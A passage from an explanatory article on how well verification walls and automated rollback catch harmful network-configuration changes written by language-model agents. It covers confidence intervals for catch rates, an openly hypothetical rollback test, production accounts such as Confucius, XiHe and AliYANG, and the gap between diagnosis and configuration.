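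The example wall's 95% catch rate is uncertain in the same way. If it came from a test in which the wall caught 95 of 100 harmful diffs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. Across that range, with everything else unchanged, between 0.2% and 1.3% of accepted changes could be harmful. Bilal and colleagues ask researchers to report safety failures as counts as well as rates, and to give cautious intervals for rare events instead of claiming zero risk.

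### A rollback example

Rollback needs two error rates as well. Bilal and colleagues use a made-up test to show how to report them. The test rolls out an access-list diff 40 times in a sandbox, with a regression planted in the first stage of 20 rollouts and the other 20 healthy. It fixes the reachability and isolation rules, the permitted tools, a limit of 12 read calls, the length of the first stage, and a recovery deadline of 60 seconds.

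In the example, rollback starts in 18 of the harmful cases and 2 of the healthy ones. They use these numbers to illustrate the method, and nobody ran the experiment. The exact 95% intervals are:

| | Reverted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rollouts | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Healthy rollouts | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |

If a real test gave these results, the system could therefore still fail to react to almost a third of harmful rollouts. The overall rollback rate, 20 of 40, would be useless because it depends mainly on how many harmful cases the testers included. Bilal and colleagues also want the report to include how many rollbacks finished and how long recovery took.

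Because so few of the changes accepted by the wall are harmful, about 95% of the rollbacks would undo good changes. If all 869 accepted changes went through this rollback system, it would on average revert 4.5 of the 5 harmful ones and 86 of the 864 healthy ones. The 4.5 is optimistic, because engineers often derive the wall and the health signals from the same list of rules, so the health signals may also miss the harmful changes that pass the wall.

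### Accounts from production

*Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a system Meta uses to manage its network. For critical operations, Confucius relies on Meta's existing network validation methods and adds its own validation framework to prevent regressions. Both are consistent with a verification wall. Confucius has been used for two years and has 60 applications, but these figures don't measure how many harmful changes the validation stopped or let through, and some of the applications may never change a device.

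Meta also uses agents to investigate incidents. In an engineer's account published by @Scale (2026), the company reports that these agents cut the time from detecting a problem to mitigating it by 60%. This self-reported figure measures the speed of incident response rather than the safety of configuration changes.

XiHe, presented at SIGCOMM in August 2026, is a group of agents that looks for the causes of failures in a global cloud network and presents them as a graph that operators can check. Its developers report that in 12 months it assisted with over 3,000 incidents, was 94.6% accurate, and reduced the time operators spent finding causes by 25.8%. A wrong diagnosis from XiHe wastes an engineer's time, but it changes the network only if somebody acts on it.

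AliYANG is closer to a verification wall. It represents configurations from different manufacturers in one common data model, and its developers report three years in production on hundreds of thousands of devices. Language models help extend the manufacturers' data models, design the common one, and write the code that translates between them. This is evidence that language models can contribute to configuration management at a large operator, but it doesn't cover agents that write individual diffs, and the three years refer to the whole system, not to the language models alone. A single mistake in the translation code could also affect every configuration that passes through it.

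### The gap between capability and assurance

Bilal and colleagues conclude that the evidence for language-model agents is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but much weaker for configuration change and recovery, a difference they call the "capability–assurance gap". Among the 13 operational systems in their survey, six of the eight that only read had a connection to production, such as real incidents or a deployment report, compared with one of the five that could write.

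Thirteen systems are too few for a precise estimate, and Bilal and colleagues warn against treating these counts as typical of the field. They also didn't have a second person screen and classify the papers independently. The difference between agents that only read from the network and agents that change it is still plausible, because operators can try a diagnosis agent on live incidents at little risk, which makes studies of such agents easier to run and publish.

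Strong evidence about an agent can show that it performs poorly. The benchmark OpenRCA, one of the survey's sources, has 335 failures from three companies' systems, and the best agent fully resolved only a small fraction of them. XiHe was much more accurate, but on a different task in its developers' own network, so the two results can't be compared directly.

The newer accounts mostly support the survey's conclusion. XiHe and Meta's investigation agents add to the evidence on diagnosis. AliYANG somewhat weakens the contrast between diagnosis and configuration, because it uses language models for configuration work in production, though the models don't make the live changes themselves. Recent experiments on repair and configuration tested agents that write changes, sometimes with a verifier, but only on emulated or virtual networks. Zhang and colleagues also argue in their review that the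 amount of automation in a network is a poor measure of whether it can be trusted to make changes. Language models have improved how systems interpret requests and draft changes, but these improvements don't determine when a system should be allowed to apply those changes.

There may also be little production experience so far. IETF's *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a working draft, places today's operator networks at level 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), with automation that mainly follows set policies and reacts to events. None of the production figures above is a false acceptance rate for agent-written diffs, so for now a team can get that number only by testing its own wall.
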